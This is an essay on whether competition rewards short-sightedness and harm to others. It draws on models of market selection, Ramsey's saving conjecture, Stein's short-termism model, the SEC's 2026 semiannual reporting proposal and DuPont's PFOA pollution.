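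The study of car dealers examined closures directly, which Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish from missing data. In 20 per cent of cases, a dealer in the bonus scheme chose an option that earned less than an alternative would have, at an average cost of $18,453 a year. Competition reduced these mistakes. In markets where the largest dealer had about 4 per cent of sales, 11.6 per cent of dealers chose the wrong contract, compared with 22.9 per cent in markets where the largest had nearly 72 per cent.

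But competition seems to have had this effect by making the surviving dealers choose better, rather than by closing bad ones. When Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealers that closed during the three years, their estimates hardly changed. Three years is a short time for selection to work, though. Dealers in the most competitive quarter of cases still made mistakes 17 per cent of the time. The average mistake cost about 6 per cent of a typical dealer's yearly bonus, and a company that can afford that loss can probably cover the cost of modest restraint too.

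### Imitation and incentives

The trap remains even if selection among companies is weak, because harmful behaviour can also spread by imitation. Suppose 1 per cent of an industry dumps its waste, and these companies grow by 5 per cent a year while the rest grow by 3 per cent. If no company changes its policy, the dumpers will make up half the industry after about 239 years. Suppose instead that all companies grow equally fast, but each clean company looks at one randomly chosen rival a year and, if that rival is dumping, copies it half the time. Dumpers will make up more than half the industry after eleven years.

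*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the replicator equation to model how trading behaviour spreads through imitation and flows of capital. But imitation depends on what rivals can see, so infinite scroll, which anyone with a phone can study, is easier to copy than secret accounting fraud.

Like Hardin's herders, managers can work out for themselves that dumping is cheaper, without an example to copy. If their pay depends on profit, they also have a personal reason to do it. An entire industry could start dumping in the same year without any company growing, shrinking or closing.

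Rönn's claim that natural selection causes the trap is weaker for companies than for viruses, but most of his argument about harm to others doesn't depend on that claim. His argument about short-term thinking is weakened more, because managers, unlike natural selection, can plan decades ahead. Whether competition makes companies short-sighted depends on what investors and employers reward.

The difference also affects how quickly a remedy works. If dumping spread only because clean companies failed, a tax on waste would work slowly, as clean companies replaced dumpers. Managers who respond to incentives can stop dumping as soon as the tax makes it more expensive than treating the waste.

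### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson worries that selection among whole cultures is now too weak. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that there were once many small peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease removed those whose customs served them badly. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few very large cultures, which rarely die and whose shared values now change faster. Hanson thinks these values can drift in harmful directions, much as a gene can deteriorate when selection no longer removes its faulty copies.

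He is less worried about technology and business methods, because these vary within a society and companies can drop the bad ones. But a norm that nearly everyone shares, such as the usual number of children, has few competitors. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries.

Falling birth rates are weak evidence of drift in general, since contraception, women's education and the cost of housing could explain much of the fall. Selection among cultures hasn't stopped either. Hanson himself expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of the population if nothing else changes. A culture that spreads isn't necessarily good for its members or its neighbours. The Ngogo chimpanzees, for example, expanded their territory after killing chimpanzees from a neighbouring group.

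Hanson and Rönn could both be right, because thousands of companies may compete too hard over costs while a handful of cultures barely compete. But Rönn's remedy is more worldwide coordination, whereas on Hanson's account a mistake that every society shares is the hardest kind to correct, because no society is left to show that another way works better. This objection is stronger against worldwide agreement on how people should live than against a fishing quota, which governments can change if the fish don't recover.

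## Do markets favour the patient?

Selection among companies may be weak, but selection among their owners could work differently. People who save more of their income end up with more wealth, which they can use to buy control of mines, boats and factories. If markets shift ownership towards patient people in this way, competition should eventually lengthen time horizons, the opposite of what Rönn claims.

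### Ramsey's two classes

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey ended *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) by conjecturing that if families lived for ever and discounted the future at different rates, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant an income so high that more would do a family no good.

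Suppose one family discounts the future at 3 per cent a year and another at 5, and the interest rate is 4 per cent. The patient family saves, because the interest more than makes up for the wait. The impatient family would rather have the money now, so it spends its savings. As the patient family's wealth grows, capital becomes less scarce and the interest rate falls towards 3 per cent. At that rate the patient family stops adding to its wealth, and the impatient family has nothing left.

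Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the conjecture for an economy that has settled down. He showed that if nobody can borrow against future wages, the economy has only one constant equilibrium, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Truman Bewley found in 1982 that if households can borrow, the impatient eventually consume nothing, because they have pledged all their later wages to pay for earlier spending.

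Becker's result left open whether an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does. Whoever owns the capital at the start, the most patient household owns all of it after some finite time, and wages and interest then settle towards constant levels. The proof treats time as continuous, as Ramsey did. In models where households make decisions once per period, economists have found equilibria with endless cycles, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

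Mitra and Sorger also assume a fixed number of households that live for ever, foresee all future wages and interest rates, and ignore their own effect on prices. The last assumption is odd when one household owns everything. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes models by Sorger in which households realise they have some power over the capital market. All of them then keep some capital, probably because a large owner saves less to keep returns high.

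The theory could explain why interest rates are much lower than the discount rates people show in experiments. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. In Ramsey's equilibrium the interest rate matches the discount rate of the people who own the capital, so it can be 3 per cent even if most of the population is very impatient.

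Comparisons between countries also provide some evidence. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* reports that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting trade and income surpluses and accumulate foreign assets. But a growing fortune doesn't prove its owner is patient. Discussing Thomas Piketty's work, the economist Philip Trammell notes that the capital of the rich grows faster partly because they save more, but mainly because large fortunes earn higher returns.

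### The survival index

Unlike Ramsey's families, who know the future, real investors have to guess it. In 1981 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley began to study what they named the market selection hypothesis, that markets shift wealth from people who decide badly to people who decide well. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they proved that under certain conditions only patience and accurate beliefs matter for survival, and attitudes to risk make no difference.

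They measure patience by the discount factor, *β*, which is the weight a person gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. A discount factor of 0.97 corresponds to a discount rate of about 3 per cent. The survival index is:

survival index = ln *β* − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the true probability of an event, *q* is the probability the investor gives it, and the sum covers all possible events. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. If an investor's index is lower than another's, their share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

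Take two investors with the same beliefs and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95. Assume logarithmic utility, which means that a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. The patient investor then spends 3 per cent of their wealth each year and the impatient one 5 per cent. Because they agree about the future, they hold the same investments and earn the same returns. The patient investor's consumption relative to the other's therefore grows over a century by a factor of:

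(0.97/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8

If two investors start with equal wealth, the more patient one consumes less than the other for about the first 25 years. After a century, the more patient one consumes nearly five times as much and owns 89 per cent of their combined wealth.

Patience can also make up for bad judgement. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, but the patient investor thinks 60 per cent of years are good. The penalty for this mistake is 0.0204, slightly less than the 0.0208 advantage from patience, so they still win in the end. If they thought 61 per cent of years were good, they would lose. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that when a patient investor with mistaken beliefs takes over, asset prices come to reflect the mistake and stay wrong.

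Investors who lose their wealth can still influence prices. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes an investor whose share of consumption shrinks to zero but whose beliefs still affect the value of very long-term bonds.

### When patient investors lose

Blume and Easley's result requires total output to stay within fixed limits. In a growing economy, the outcome also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the patient investor's utility from consuming *c* is −1/*c*, which makes extra consumption lose value faster than logarithmic utility does. This investor expects to be richer later and so wants to spend more now, which lowers their index from −0.030 to −0.060. The impatient investor still has logarithmic utility and an index of −0.051, and so takes over.

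The result also requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible event. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders buy the same asset. One correctly expects it to double in value each period, while the other expects it to triple and therefore saves more. By the tenth period, the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 2.5 per cent. If the traders could bet on the asset's return, the optimist would lose money on those bets and eventually lose the wealth to the other trader.

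The optimist wins without being more patient because success in this market depends on how much a trader saves, whatever the reason. Even a patient trader with accurate beliefs may not survive. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay constructed an economy with only money and one risky asset, in which such a trader was driven out.

Sudden losses can eliminate good investors as well. In the model of *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), fund managers go out of business if they lose too much. Rational managers spread their money as widely as possible, so they all hold the same portfolio. Each is more likely to survive than an irrational manager, who puts everything into a few assets, but a severe enough crash ruins all the rational managers at once. Some irrational managers always survive because they made different bets.

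A simpler obstacle is that people die. In the same article, Ramsey considered people who live for a limited time and don't care about their heirs. They save when young and spend it all before they die, so no class of savers takes over. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) assumes that people can leave their wealth to descendants, whose patience is independent of their parents'. In this model, patient people are richer on average but don't own everything.

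If a patient investor has a discount factor of 0.97 and an impatient one has 0.95, thirty years of saving nearly doubles the patient investor's relative wealth. An impatient heir can lose that lead just as quickly. The lead would last longer if patience ran in families, as Stefanski and Trew (2019) believe it does.

Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, modelled a growing population in which newcomers live for ever but start with no wealth, and existing residents don't take them into account. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people still own all the capital or less patient people keep some too. The likely reason is that patient newcomers will build up wealth only if the interest rate stays above their discount rate. Somewhat less patient people will save too if the interest rate is also above theirs. In this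 model, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

So the realistic prediction is probably that patient people will own more than their share of wealth, without one household owning all of it. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) includes a model with this milder outcome, in which a few fortunes become enormous if and only if people differ in their discount factors, which measure patience.

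### Hanson's long views

Robin Hanson worries that whole cultures no longer compete enough, but he still expects competition to favour longer-term planning eventually. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that planning horizons have already grown. Predators and prey evolved brains that could plan part of a chase, and human foragers didn't look much further ahead. Farmers reliably saved grain for the winter and seed for the spring only after a lot of selection among cultures. Organisations now manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones.

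Hanson thinks competition will keep selecting whoever can plan further ahead, until families, companies or nations that care about the distant future dominate the rest. He calls this a "race to the top", because a company or nation that learns to plan well gains an advantage even if nobody else does. Rivals would therefore not need to agree on anything first, as they do with a fishing quota.

His argument depends on competition lasting long enough, but he doesn't say how long. His examples also mostly concern the ability to plan, which is different from caring about the result. A farmer who saves seed expects to eat the next harvest, but nobody who makes a plan for the year 2300 can benefit from it.

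In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson raises the difficulty of explaining why nations, religions and companies don't save more. Financial returns have long been well above the growth rate of the economy, so an organisation that reinvested everything should be able to buy influence over the future cheaply. If a fund earned 5 per cent a year in an economy growing by 3 per cent, its share of all wealth would rise almost sevenfold in a century. A fund that started with a millionth of the world's wealth would own all of it in about 720 years if returns held up, though its own saving would push them down long before then.

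High returns are weaker evidence of neglect than he suggests. They partly compensate investors for risk, and people who expect to be richer later may demand a high return even if they don't discount the future at all. But that doesn't explain why no organisation interested only in future influence has bought up the world. Hanson gives three possible explanations:

- Genes still control culture. Like Rogers, Hanson thinks selection makes parents halve the value of a benefit with each generation's delay, which he considers close to actual rates of return.
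- People reason badly about the distant future. Cultures learned long ago not to trust long plans, or large stores of wealth that somebody could steal. They put their effort into winning converts, having children, gaining prestige and fighting wars instead, because the gains are harder to steal or mismanage.
- Cultures learn slowly. They take a long view in a few areas, such as religious education, but haven't yet found a general way to make long plans or to hold assets for centuries.

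He leans towards slow learning. One of his readers objected to the genetic explanation, arguing that ageing accounts for most discounting because people have little reason to save for their old age. That may be true of people, but churches and universities don't age in the same way.

Ordinary obstacles could explain much of the puzzle without any of Hanson's theories. A 40 per cent tax on returns would cut the fund's growth from 5 per cent to 3, and its share of the world's wealth would stop growing. If a government, an invader or a dishonest trustee had a 1 in 50 chance of taking everything each year, the fund would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Once the founders die, they also can't control the people who spend the money.

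Another obstacle for companies is that their owners want to take money out. In a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) that Blume and Easley describe, companies that maximise the discounted value of their expected dividends almost surely fail in the end, while companies that follow certain other rules may survive indefinitely. If new companies vary enough, nearly all the survivors after a long time are ones that didn't maximise profits. This is the opposite of what Friedman argued. It also means a company can outlive its rivals by being more cautious than its owners would like.

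Bad planning is a problem even when the money is safe. Hanson says the world spends 8 per cent of its output on projects costing more than a billion dollars each, and that these usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth. He thinks planners have poor incentives, because a failed five-year plan can ruin a career, but someone who proposes a fifty-year plan will probably have retired before it fails. He wants better ways to reward accurate long-term forecasts, including prediction markets, in which people bet on future events.

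If Hanson is right, competition doesn't select against patience, and competitors just haven't learned to use it yet. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether he is right. University endowments, which Trammell mentions as earning unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, suggest that some institutions can already hold wealth for a long time, but they still own only a small share of the economy.

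### Costs that patient owners don't pay

The Darwinian trap could persist even in a world of patient owners. Hanson acknowledges that governments may fail to limit global warming because they can't coordinate, rather than because they don't care about the future. He also expects that coordination could still fail after long-term thinking prevails.

Patient ownership works best when owners bear the consequences of their actions. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) compares two ways of managing a resource that can run out, such as oil or ore. Under private ownership, people can buy and sell the deposits, and the most patient end up owning them. Each year they extract a fraction 1 − *β* of what is left, where *β* is their discount factor. Under public ownership, everyone gets an equal share of the income and votes on how much to extract. People's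 preferred rates depend on their patience, so the median voter's choice wins. The fraction extracted is again 1 − *β*, but *β* is now the median discount factor.

If the most patient people have a discount factor of 0.97 and the median is 0.95, private owners extract 3 per cent of the remaining stock each year and the public extracts 5 per cent. After fifty years, 22 per cent of the original stock is left under private ownership and 8 per cent under public ownership. Slower extraction also raises long-run growth. If capital earns 30 per cent of national income and the resource earns 10 per cent, growth is about 0.3 percentage points a year higher under private ownership.

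Private ownership also makes incomes more unequal, since only the most patient receive income from the resource. Borissov and Pakhnin considered the possibility that inequality leads to unrest, which could make people less patient or waste part of what the economy produces. If the effect of unrest is large enough, the economy grows faster under public ownership. With a suitable tax on capital income, however, private ownership can produce faster growth and less inequality than public ownership.

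Borissov and Pakhnin's private owners conserve the resource because whatever they leave in the ground still belongs to them next year. The analysis explicitly excludes shared deposits, such as an oil reservoir beneath several properties. Others can take the oil a patient driller leaves there, just as they can take the fish a patient fisher leaves in the Baltic. Suphaphiphat, Peretto and Valente (2015), in *Endogenous Growth and Property Rights Over Renewable Resources*, found that a renewable resource can run out even with full property rights, but that this is more likely when anyone may use it.

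The model also leaves out pollution. Like Hardin's herders, a mine owner may bear only a small part of the damage, so dumping waste can be profitable even for an owner who doesn't discount the future at all. Voters who live near the mine might choose differently, but in Borissov and Pakhnin's model they vote only on how fast to extract.

Blume and Easley's survival index has no term for harm to others, because traders in their model affect one another only through the market. If passing on costs raises an investor's returns, the gain can outweigh the effect of impatience. With logarithmic utility, an investor's wealth grows each year by a factor equal to the discount factor times the gross return. If a patient investor with a discount factor of 0.97 pays to treat waste and earns 5 per cent, her wealth grows by 1.9 per cent a year (0.97 × 1.05 ≈ 1.019). If an impatient investor with a discount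 factor of 0.95 dumps the waste and earns 7.5 per cent, his wealth grows by 2.1 per cent (0.95 × 1.075 ≈ 1.021), and he slowly comes to hold nearly all of their combined wealth. The wealth of a patient investor who also dumps waste grows by 4.3 per cent and soon overtakes both.

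## Are stock-market companies short-sighted?

A company with patient shareholders can still act impatiently, because managers decide what to spend and shareholders see little beyond the accounts. Short-termism means taking a smaller early return over a more valuable later one because of outside pressure. Critics have blamed the stock market for it since at least 1980, when an article in the *Harvard Business Review* warned that managers' devotion to short-term returns was making American companies less competitive.

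Many economists doubted that stock-market companies are short-sighted. If investors can tell that a manager has inflated this year's profit at the expense of later ones, the trick will only lower the share price, so a manager who cares about the price has no reason to try it. The economist Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, identified the flaw in this argument.

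### Stein's model

In Stein's model, part of a company's earnings will last and part is luck, and nobody can observe the two parts separately. Investors therefore treat a rise in earnings as partly good news about later years. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's without outsiders seeing it, for example by spending less on looking after customers or charging prices that will drive customers away later.

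Suppose investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and expect a fifth of any surprise in earnings to last. If managers raise this year's earnings by $1 by borrowing from next year's, investors expect an extra 20 cents in every later year, which is worth $2 today. The managers own shares and will sell 5 per cent of them this year. In proportion to their holding, they gain the $1 as a dividend and 10 cents from selling at the higher price. They bear only 95 per cent of next year's cost, because they will have sold the other shares by then. They gain overall as long as the borrowing reduces next year's earnings by less than about $1.27. So they turn down hidden investments that return less than 27 per cent, although shareholders would want any that return more than 10.

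In general, the lowest return that managers accept on a hidden investment is:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*) − 1

Here *r* is the return investors want, *π* is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell, and *α* is the fraction of an earnings surprise that investors expect to last. With *r* at 10 per cent, the formula gives:

| Shares managers expect to sell | Established company (*α* = 0.2) | Start-up (*α* = 0.02) |
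|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 17% | 13% |
| 5% | 27% | 17% |
| 10% | 47% | 25% |

Investors expect managers to do this and allow for it. Suppose a company would naturally earn $100 million a year, but every year its managers borrow $10 million from the next year's earnings, which lowers those earnings by $12 million. After the first year, the company reports $98 million a year, and investors add back the $2 million to estimate what it would naturally earn.

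If the managers stop borrowing, last year's borrowing still reduces this year's earnings, so they report $88 million. Investors can't see that they have stopped, so they estimate the company's underlying earnings at $90 million instead of $100 million, and its value falls by $20 million. If investors instead trusted managers not to borrow, each manager would gain by fooling them. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

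The model doesn't depend on foolish investors or evolution. No company has to fail, grow or copy another, and even a company with no competitors could get stuck in the same short-sighted behaviour. The company's own shareholders bear the loss, so the short-sightedness doesn't harm outsiders.

Even if managers don't plan to sell shares, *π* rises when they face a hostile takeover that would force them to sell, when a company short of cash may have to issue new shares, or when the board ties pay to the share price. Stein's model therefore predicts more short-termism in companies that fear a takeover or need to raise money, and less in those with plenty of cash.

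### Surveys and investment records

The best-known evidence is a survey of 401 finance chiefs that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal carried out in 2003 and published in 2005. According to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal by the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, 78 per cent were willing to give up at least a small amount of long-term value to smooth earnings. The figure doesn't show how much value they gave up. Smoothing can also mean reporting less in a good year, which is different from Stein's constant borrowing.

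Other surveys fit his formula more closely. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites one from 1995 in which companies demanded higher returns from new investments than their cost of capital would justify. They may have had a good reason, though, because a sensible board will demand a higher return if the people who propose projects usually exaggerate the benefits.

In 2015 John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with similar private ones. The listed companies invested less, and raised investment less when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts when *α* is high. This is probably the best evidence for his mechanism, although companies choose whether to list, and those that stay private may differ in ways the researchers couldn't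 measure.

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied cancer drugs and found that companies put too little research into treatments that need long trials. Trials take longer when patients are likely to survive longer, so drugs for early-stage cancer need longer trials than drugs for late-stage cancer. Impatience could explain the lack of research, but so could patents, which give even a perfectly patient company a reason to prefer drugs with short trials. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, so if a patent lasts 20 years, a drug that needs 3 years of trials has 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs 12 has only 8.

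In a 2023 paper, Stephen Terry tried to estimate how much the pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts costs the whole economy. Companies that only just met the forecasts had slower growth in research spending than others, and managers who only just missed them earned less. Terry built these patterns into a model of economic growth and concluded that the pressure slows growth. But in his model, profit targets also stop managers from spending the company's money for their own benefit, so shareholders may want to keep the targets.

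Stein warned that company accounts are a poor place to look for short-termism, because managers are most likely to cut investments that outsiders can't see and least likely to cut visible ones such as a new factory. His one suggestive case involved a change in accounting rules. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a fund to invest in young technology companies. The company left their losses out of its own profits until 1985, when it had to start including them. The fund invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while the company's own research budget kept growing. One case can't show that the rule caused the drop, so Stein wanted to know whether other companies had done the same.

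### The case against

The Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that the harms people blame on stock-market short-termism are unproven, probably minor, false, or due to something else. He thinks pollution and the mistreatment of workers come more from selfishness than from distorted time horizons. The same distinction separates Rönn's two claims, and cases such as Picher suggest Roe is right on this point.

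Quick trading by investors doesn't have to make companies impatient, though critics often point to it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a factory's modernisation long before it pays off, because the share price rises when other investors recognise the modernisation's value. This works only if they can recognise that value, and in Stein's model managers cut the investments that nobody can see.

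The economist Steven Kaplan reviewed the record in 2017 and argued that if companies had been sacrificing the future for decades, the damage should have shown up by then. Instead, corporate profits were close to their highest ever, and investors were paying high prices for shares. This is good evidence against a steadily worsening decline, but weaker evidence against the kind of loss in Stein's model, where the example company always earns 2 per cent less than it could and the gap never grows. Profits can also be high because companies face little competition.

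Barzuza and Talley (2019), in *Long-Term Bias*, argue that managers are often too fond of long projects. Managers tend to be optimistic about their own plans, and they may not learn for years that a long project was a mistake. A little optimism about each stage also makes a long project look much better than it is. If a plan has five stages, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 17 per cent chance. A manager who puts each stage at 80 per cent will put the whole plan at 33 per cent, nearly twice the true figure.

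Barzuza and Talley illustrate managers' bias toward long-term projects with Marissa Mayer's attempt to revive Yahoo, AOL's local news network Patch, and an engine technology at the truck maker Navistar. In 2016 Mayer defended her record by saying many technology turnarounds take five to seven years. Three failures chosen with hindsight can't show how common the bias is, since a list of long projects that succeeded would be just as easy to write. But the argument does explain why impatient shareholders might be useful. Barzuza and Talley think hedge funds that demand quick results can restrain managers who are too attached to their plans.

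The evidence is mixed on how companies fare after these hedge funds intervene. Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang found that the targets' rise in value did not fade within five years, while Martijn Cremers and his colleagues found that targets did worse in the long run than similar companies. Another study found that targets cut research spending but produced more patents, which were also cited more often. The targets may have cut waste, or they may have cut the research that would have taken longest.

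### High prices for distant profits

Investors do pay for distant profits in some cases. A company that earns nothing for ten years and then $1 billion a year for ever is worth about $3.9 billion today if investors want a return of 10 per cent. Investors who looked only five years ahead would pay nothing for it.

In the 1980s, economists who doubted short-termism pointed to Genentech and other biotechnology start-ups, which had high share prices and no profits. Stein answered that start-ups are a special case. Investors can learn almost nothing from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so its managers gain little by inflating them. Analysts joked that they didn't worry about such companies' current earnings until they turned positive.

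The same reasoning applies to AI companies in 2026. If investors value an AI company mainly for profits it may earn in the 2030s, they are not demanding quick profits. We can't infer much from this about a bank or a food manufacturer, or about how the AI company will behave once it has steady earnings to protect. A high share price also doesn't prove that investors have judged the future correctly, and some may only hope to sell to somebody more optimistic.

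Investors can also put pressure on a company through other figures. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied companies that must choose between pursuing growth and pursuing profit margins while the stock market's emphasis shifts between the two. A company may neglect its costs if investors judge it by sales growth, or neglect its customers if they judge it by profits.

### Reporting less often

The most popular remedy is to publish results less often. American companies reported quarterly sales from 1946 to 1953 and half-yearly results from 1955, and have filed full quarterly reports since 1970. Other countries have changed their rules more recently. In its review of the research, the SEC describes the effects on companies' decisions as mixed.

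| Place | Change | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1970 | From yearly to half-yearly to quarterly reports | A large fall in investment, and less innovation |
| European Union | From half-yearly to quarterly reports | More overproduction, and more cuts in spending that managers could postpone |
| United Kingdom, 2007–2014 | Quarterly reports became compulsory, then optional | No significant effect on investment |
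| Singapore | Quarterly reports compulsory above a certain size | Smaller companies lost value, but there was no sign of short-sighted investment |
| Austria | Quarterly reports became optional | Few companies stopped, but most left out the explanatory notes |

A company can raise its reported profit by overproducing, because this spreads a factory's fixed costs over more goods, including unsold ones.

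The American results support Stein best, but they come from a stock market with far fewer professional investors and much slower information. The British results can't show what would happen if companies published their earnings half as often, so they are weaker evidence against the remedy than they look. Britain's quarterly statements didn't have to include sales or earnings, and many companies left them out. When the rule requiring these statements ended, fewer than 10 per cent of companies stopped issuing quarterly reports, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

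Reporting less often also has drawbacks. Investors who can afford other sources of information, such as satellite images of retailers' car parks, gain an advantage over those who can't. The others may then demand a higher return. If the required return rises from 10 to 11 per cent, a profit twenty years away loses a sixth of its present value, which would discourage the long-term investments that the reform was meant to help. One study of American companies between 1951 and 1973 found that those reporting more often had a lower cost of capital. Investors might also react more strongly to a half-yearly figure than to a quarterly one, because luck affects it less.

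### The American proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting about 6,000 companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. In a 2019 survey by the stock exchange Nasdaq, the median company spent $75,000 and 300 hours of staff time on each quarterly report, so the savings would be modest for a large company but could matter to a small one.

By 8 August, Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who has tracked the letters to the SEC, had found that 99.5 per cent of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The opponents' campaign, Keep It Quarterly, complains in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the agency intends to go ahead anyway. The SEC doesn't have to count letters as votes, and large companies and business associations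 support the change.

The SEC's rule on half-yearly reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, half-yearly reporting could begin in 2027.

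Letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly might not relieve much of the pressure on managers. CFA Institute's *The New SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026) describes a survey of accounting chiefs at about 50 very large companies. Of these, 58 per cent would probably switch to half-yearly reports, but all of that group said they would still announce earnings every quarter. Share prices react mainly to these announcements, which often come out before the full report. Larger American companies issue an earnings announcement with 92 per cent of their quarterly and annual filings, compared with 56 per cent for smaller companies, so the rule would probably change more for small companies.

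A company that wants to go further faces the same difficulty as Stein's honest manager. Sam Rines, a strategist at the investment firm WisdomTree, told the journalist Suzanne McGee that fund managers might sell shares in any established company that made the switch. Investors may suspect that a company that discloses less is hiding something.

The SEC doubts that the frequency of reports has much effect on investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. It suggests that executive pay and profit forecasts may matter more. The law professor James Park would keep quarterly reports and also make companies publish their forecasts and the assumptions behind them. He argues that better-informed investors would react less to a single bad quarter, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022).

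### Longer vesting, loyalty votes and a new exchange

Executives receive much of their pay in shares they can't sell until a set date, when the shares vest. A later date lowers *π* in Stein's formula. If managers expect to sell 2 per cent of their shares this year instead of 5, the return they demand in the established company falls from 27 per cent to 17. But Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in 2017 that companies' investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. Spreading the dates out, or making executives keep some shares after they leave, would avoid a single date when the share price matters most to them.

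Longer vesting is sound in theory because it makes managers wait for the results of investments that outsiders can't see. It does nothing about the overconfident managers Barzuza and Talley describe, who would gladly keep their shares. It also can't protect a company that has to raise money from new investors next year.

Loyalty voting gives long-term shareholders extra votes, and French law makes it the default for listed companies. It makes takeovers and hedge-fund campaigns harder, which should also lower *π*. However, the longest-standing shareholders are often founders and controlling families, so the extra votes may mainly protect the people in charge. Whether that helps depends on whether the company's problem was impatient investors or a manager with a bad long-term plan.

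The Long-Term Stock Exchange, founded by the American entrepreneur Eric Ries, asks its listed companies to publish policies on subjects like long-term strategy and executive pay. It has also asked the SEC to make quarterly reporting optional. Few companies have joined, and those that have were probably already more interested in the long term, so their later performance won't show whether the exchange changed anything. They can also list on an ordinary exchange, where investors still react to their quarterly earnings.

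## Does competition reward firms for passing on costs?

A company that plans decades ahead may still decide to pollute. In 1984 managers at the chemical company DuPont learned that PFOA, which the company used to make Teflon, had reached the drinking water near their plant in West Virginia. DuPont's scientists already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. The managers considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

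Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what was at stake.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | $369 million |
| Fines and settlements DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |

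The estimate of harm is low because it covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage. For society, the incinerator would have been worth its cost even if it had prevented only 6 per cent of that harm. But the fines and settlements were what mattered to shareholders, and spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes sense only if the chance of the penalty is above 19 per cent.

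The penalty was small in 1984 terms mainly because it came so late. DuPont's largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth only about $31 million when discounted to 1984 at that year's interest rate of 9.8 per cent. At 5 per cent, all the payments together would have been worth about $300 million and an incinerator running until 2013 would have cost about $27 million, so a 9 per cent chance of getting caught would have justified the incinerator. A more patient company would have been easier to deter, unless it expected nobody to find out.

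Nobody knows how likely DuPont's managers thought it was that the company would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales think the managers put the chance below 19 per cent, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. First, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took up a farming family's case. Second, DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, the plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to fund a study of 65,000 people. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 per cent.

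That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a different lawyer with different evidence might also have caught DuPont. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let companies report chemical risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies evidently often hid such risks, and they usually got away with it.

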